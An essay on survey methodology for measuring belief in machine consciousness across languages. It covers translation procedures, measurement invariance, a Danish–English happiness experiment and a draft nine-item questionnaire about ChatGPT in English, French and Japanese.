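The European Social Survey uses a method called TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Dorer (2022), in *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines*, sets out the steps, which for the French version of "ChatGPT is conscious" might go like this:

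1. **Translation.** Two translators who live in France and are native speakers of French work independently. One writes *est conscient* and the other *a une conscience*.
2. **Review.** They compare versions with a reviewer who knows how questionnaires work, and somebody points out that the noun can refer to morals.
3. **Adjudication.** If they can't agree, a person who understands both the languages and the research decides.
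4. **Pretesting.** The team tries the French questionnaire on a small number of respondents.
5. **Documentation.** The team records its choices and the reasons, so that anyone puzzled by the French results can look them up.

Dorer argues that a translator working alone has blind spots, and that surveys often need "words people say rather than words people write". She also says that the team method costs no more than back-translation, partly because the translators do the first check themselves. This is plausible, although organising the team's meeting also takes work. In practice, survey teams do not always complete every step. According to European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation*, the pretest took place in "many countries", so presumably not in all.

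Even a good team can't supply an everyday word for "sentient" in a language that has none, so it may be better to change the English question. The European Social Survey normally fixes its English text before the main translation starts, but it orders some "advance translations" while the text can still change. For the eleventh round, translators produced these in Italian and, less thoroughly, in German and Polish. Translators given "Is ChatGPT sentient?" at this stage would soon complain, and the designers could then ask everyone, Americans included, whether ChatGPT can feel pleasure or pain.

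Researchers sometimes revise even well-established questions. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues reworked a 21-item scale that had been in the European Social Survey since its first round, and tested it with cognitive interviews in more than one culture (*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, 2025).

In a cognitive interview, respondents explain how they understood a question. An interviewer might ask what "conscious" brought to mind, or whether the respondent would use the same word for a sleeping dog. A French respondent who says "No, it has no scruples" has taken *conscience* in its moral sense. A dozen interviews can show that a reading exists but not how common it is. To find out, a pollster could add an open question to a larger pilot survey and count how many respondents gave each reading.

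Asking people whether a question is easy to understand is less informative. When Sarda Gou and colleagues developed the English scale, 98 people picked the easiest of three wordings for each of its 14 ideas. The wording chosen for subjectivity, "has its own identity", is easy to read, but it also applies to things without subjective experience, such as most football clubs.

### Measurement invariance

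Once the answers are in, researchers can test whether several items work in the same way in each language. They usually describe a person's answer to one item with the equation

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer, for example a rating from 1 to 7. The underlying belief, η (eta), might be how much feeling the person thinks ChatGPT has. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the answer rises when the belief rises by one unit. The intercept τ (tau) is the answer we would expect from someone whose η is zero. The error ε (epsilon) covers everything else, such as slips and passing moods, and averages to zero.

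Researchers distinguish three levels of measurement invariance.

- **Configural invariance** means that the same items belong together in each country. If "can feel sad" goes with feeling pain in one country and with reasoning in another, it fails.
- **Metric invariance** means that the loadings (λ) are also equal. A one-unit difference in belief then has the same effect on the answers everywhere. According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, researchers can then compare relationships, for instance how strongly belief in machine feelings goes with wanting to protect machines.
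- **Scalar invariance** means that the intercepts (τ) are equal as well, and only then can researchers compare averages.

To test this, they fit a statistical model to all the groups at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ, then requiring equal loadings, and finally requiring equal intercepts too. If the model fits much worse after either requirement is added, that level of invariance fails. *Measurement invariance and cross-linguistic validation of the PSS-4 in university context* reports a typical failure. The language versions of a four-item stress scale passed the metric test but failed the scalar one, so their averages were not strictly comparable.

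The next table uses invented numbers to show why the intercept matters. Suppose in country B the verb for "feel" also covers detecting things, so even people who think ChatGPT feels nothing give it a 2 on average instead of a 1.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief (η) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Loading (λ) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Intercept (τ) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average answer (τ + λη) | 3.4 | 4.0 |

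People in country B believe less in the machine's feelings but give higher ratings. Within each country the item works well, since people with stronger beliefs give higher ratings. An item can go wrong in this way even without translation. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats* explains that different intercepts could bias comparisons between people who answered the same questions online and on paper.

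If the survey had three more items with the same loading and no faulty verb, country B would score 0.4 lower than country A on each of those and 0.6 higher on the faulty one. The scalar test would fail because of that item. But if all four items contained the faulty verb, country B would score 0.6 higher on every one. The scale would pass the test, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that people in country B believe more strongly in the machine's feelings. The test detects when the difference between countries varies from item to item, but it can miss an error that affects all the items equally, which is a good reason to vary the verbs in a questionnaire.

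### What the Italian results can and can't establish

Sarda Gou and colleagues gave the Italian scale to 200 native speakers, who rated a rock, a humanoid robot, a dog and a human. The table compares the results with those of 200 people who had used the English version. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely people's answers to the different items correlate, with a maximum of 1.

| | Rock | Robot | Dog | Human |
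|---|---|---|---|---|
| English average (1 to 5) | 1.20 | 2.83 | 3.87 | 4.90 |
| Italian average (1 to 5) | 1.16 | 2.68 | 3.77 | 4.90 |
| English alpha | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Italian alpha | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The Italian alphas are respectable, and those for the human are lower partly because people's answers varied so little. The four entities also rank in the same order in both languages. Sarda Gou and colleagues conclude that the results are evidence of measurement invariance across languages and cultures.

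A scale can be perfectly reliable even if an item's intercept is badly off, because Cronbach's alpha depends on how answers vary together within one group. If a mistranslation raised every Italian's answer to one item by half a point, the answers would vary together exactly as before, and alpha would not change.

The ranking isn't much help in checking the translation either, because the four entities' scores are so far apart. If a faulty translation had raised the Italian robot scores by one point, the robot would have averaged 3.68, still just below the dog. Any tolerable translation would probably put a rock below a robot and a human at the top.

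Configural invariance is uncertain too. When Sarda Gou and colleagues analysed the English ratings of the robot, the items formed two groups, one about experience and identity and the other about planning and remembering. They report no such analysis of the Italian ratings. Italians rated the robot 0.15 lower than English speakers did, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and nobody can yet tell whether this reflects a difference in beliefs or in wording. The researchers could test configural invariance using the answers they already have.

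Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, tested measurement invariance for a ten-item scale about how empathetic a system seems. They combined human and AI translations with back-translation and panels of bilingual experts. When one panel could not find a satisfactory Chinese wording for "seemed emotionally intelligent", the researchers convened another. They then tested 400 people in an English and a Chinese sample, and found support for configural, metric and scalar invariance.

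The scale passed the scalar test even though the English and Chinese wordings don't match exactly. For instance, "The system sympathized with me" became *gai xitong neng yu wo gongqing*, which is closer to "the system *can* empathise with me". Such small differences may not matter much. The two groups rated an empathetic system alike, but Chinese participants rated a system that showed no empathy substantially higher than English-speaking participants did. Because the scale passed the test, this gap is better evidence of a difference in judgement than the 0.15 points on the Italian scale, though the test can't rule out an error that all the items share.

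This level of checking seems unusual. Schmidmaier and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 studies that adapted scales. Few of those studies reported systematic pretests, and even fewer gave statistical evidence that the versions were equivalent.

### A single question about consciousness

Most headlines about public belief in machine consciousness are each based on a single survey question, but invariance tests need several. A yes-or-no question gives one percentage per country. Instead of an intercept, it has a threshold, which is the amount of belief a person needs before saying yes. A high percentage could mean strong belief or a low threshold, and researchers can't tell which without other questions to compare it with.

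In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes and answer questions in their native languages. On a five-point item, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious. When the researchers asked participants to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, nearly a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

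These results don't contradict each other, since people can believe that a chatbot is conscious and still notice its conversation first. But many participants may have had no opinion about its consciousness until they saw the item, and then used "conscious" to mean that it followed what they said. A single rating can't distinguish that use of the word from a belief that the chatbot is conscious.

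Anchoring vignettes are one way to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Respondents rate the machine and a few short descriptions of other things on the same scale. Suppose a woman in Rome rates the consciousness of a thermostat at 1, a dog at 5 and ChatGPT at 3, and a man in Seoul rates them at 3, 7 and 5. His rating of ChatGPT is higher, but both place it midway between the thermostat and the dog, so they may differ only in how they use the scale.

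According to Lolle and Andersen (2013), in *Er danskerne så lykkelige* ("Are Danes so happy?"), this method assumes that respondents use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the main question, and that people in every language group see the same level in each vignette. Researchers developed the method for questions about people. In one comparison of job satisfaction in seven countries, Denmark dropped a couple of places from the top after researchers adjusted the answers. In a comparison of life satisfaction in the Netherlands and the United States, the adjustment made little difference.

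Both assumptions are harder to defend for machines. People might use "conscious" to mean awake when they rate a dog and clever when they rate a chatbot. They might also disagree about the dog itself, especially if some have learned that *yishi* belongs only to humans. A vignette about a person, such as a patient who is awake but feels no pain after an injection, would probably cause less disagreement.

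### Happy and *lykkelig*

Researchers can also randomly assign bilingual people to answer the question in one language or the other. If the groups are large enough, they should hold much the same beliefs, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the language of the questionnaire. Nobody seems to have done this with questions about machine consciousness, but Lolle and Andersen did it with questions about happiness.

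Danes regularly come near the top of international rankings of life satisfaction. Lolle and Andersen suspected that the wording of the questions was part of the reason. They predicted that Danes would be drawn to *tilfreds* ("satisfied") but would hesitate to call themselves *lykkelig*, which suggests a deeper joy than English "happy". They sent questionnaires to social science students at Aalborg University, half in Danish and half in English, and 1,408 students replied, about 37% of those contacted.

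The table shows how many chose the top answer, such as "very happy". Gamma measures how strongly one group tends to give higher answers than the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value here means the students who answered in Danish tended to give higher answers.

| Question, with the survey it came from | Top answer in Danish | Top answer in English | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with life (Eurobarometer) | 52% | 41% | 0.22 |
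| Happy (European Values Study) | 29% | 44% | −0.31 |
| Happy (International Social Survey Programme) | 25% | 44% | −0.41 |

A gamma of −0.41 means that if we paired students from the two groups at random and ignored ties, the one who answered in English would give the happier answer about 70% of the time. That is a large effect for a change of language, and the word being translated, "happy", is far more familiar than "sentient".

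Danish students may not understand "happy" as British or American people do. Lolle and Andersen acknowledge this, and chose students because they read English regularly. People might also answer more freely in a foreign language, but this would not explain why the students rated themselves happier in English but less satisfied. Lolle and Andersen had predicted both results, which makes their explanation more convincing.

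One of Lolle and Andersen's comparisons showed no clear effect, even though the ends of the satisfaction scale were labelled "extremely" in English and the milder *særdeles* in Danish. On this scale from 0 to 10, the Danish version averaged 8.95 and the English 8.78, a difference small enough to be chance. Lolle and Andersen suggest that the position of the word for "now" may have changed the meaning of the Danish question, but they thought of this only afterwards. Perhaps people rely less on the exact word when they can choose a number.

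Other evidence suggests that language alone doesn't determine how happy people say they are. Lolle and Andersen cite research in which German, French and Italian speakers in Switzerland were about equally happy, and all happier than people in Germany, France and Italy. Translators can also choose a different word. The Danish questionnaire in *Measuring positive mental health and flourishing in Denmark* translates "happy" as *glad*, an everyday word less grand than *lykkelig*.

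A similar experiment about machines would be easy to run in Montreal. Half of a bilingual sample could answer "Is ChatGPT conscious?" and the other half *ChatGPT a-t-il une conscience ?* If the answers differed by 15 points, a gap of that size between France and Britain would be weak evidence that the French and the British hold different beliefs.

### Nine items about ChatGPT

The following draft asks about one machine in English, French and Japanese. Like Weisman's studies, it asks mainly about particular capacities, and it keeps the general word "conscious" as one item among several. Nobody has tested these translations, so a team would have to review them before using them.

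| "ChatGPT ..." | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| can feel pain | peut ressentir de la douleur | itami o kanjiru koto ga dekiru |
| can enjoy something | peut prendre plaisir à quelque chose | nanika o tanoshimu koto ga dekiru |
| can feel sad | peut se sentir triste | kanashimi o kanjiru koto ga dekiru |
| can feel afraid | peut avoir peur | kyōfu o kanjiru koto ga dekiru |
| can notice that a user has changed the subject | peut remarquer qu'un utilisateur a changé de sujet | riyōsha ga wadai o kaeta koto ni kizuku koto ga dekiru |
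| can remember an earlier conversation | peut se souvenir d'une conversation précédente | izen no kaiwa o omoidasu koto ga dekiru |
| knows that it is a computer program | sait qu'il est un programme informatique | jibun ga konpyūta puroguramu da to shitte iru |
| can tell right from wrong | peut distinguer le bien du mal | zen'aku o kubetsu suru koto ga dekiru |
| is conscious | est conscient | ni wa ishiki ga aru |

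The first four items are about feeling, and four is enough for a basic invariance test. Where possible, they use different verbs (in French, *ressentir*, *prendre plaisir*, *se sentir* and *avoir*), so that one poorly chosen verb is less likely to affect all four. The Japanese version is weaker in this respect because it needs *kanjiru* for three of them.

The next three items concern awareness, and people who have used ChatGPT may agree with them because they have seen it do what the items describe. The seventh item uses *jibun* ("itself"), which refers to the machine as somebody, and interviews would be needed to find out whether this affects the answers. The item about right and wrong helps detect the moral reading of *conscience*. Half the French sample could see *a une conscience* and the other half *est conscient*. If answers to the noun version correlated more strongly with answers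 to the item about right and wrong than answers to the adjective version did, the moral reading would be a likely cause.

The last item, "is conscious", would show which capacities people in each country associate with the word. Even if Japanese speakers associated *ishiki ga aru* with different capacities than English speakers associate with "conscious", researchers could still compare the answers about feeling, provided that those four items passed the scalar test. Half of each sample should see "is conscious" first and half should see it last, because answering eight questions about feelings and memory beforehand may change how people understand it.

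Respondents would answer on a five-point scale of agreement, with "I am not sure" and "I don't understand the question" as separate options, unlike in AIMS. The translators should take as much care over the scale labels as over the items, because the Danish word *særdeles* may have affected the happiness rankings.

Respondents could also rate a dog and a thermostat on the four feeling items and the general one. Someone who agrees that a thermostat can feel pain is probably using "feel" very loosely or agreeing with everything. If many respondents in one language did this, researchers would have found the kind of shared error that an invariance test can miss.

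All this would bring the questionnaire to 19 ratings. Sarda Gou and colleagues paid each of their Italian participants £2 for 56 ratings, which took about eight minutes. At the same rate, 19 ratings would take just under three minutes and cost about 70p per person. Surveying 1,000 people in each of the three languages would cost roughly £2,000 in total, or about £100 for a single question. The platform's fees would be extra, as would the translators and interviews, which may well cost more than the respondents.

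Researchers who replaced the word "sentient" in AIMS would also be unable to compare new results with those going back to 2021, unless they asked both versions of the question in at least one wave. Another drawback is that journalists would rather report one percentage than nine.

Another gap in the draft is that someone who thinks ChatGPT has purely neutral experiences could say so only through the last item, which uses the word that translates badly. To measure belief in that kind of consciousness, a pollster will need a longer explanation in every language, and interviews to check whether people understand it.
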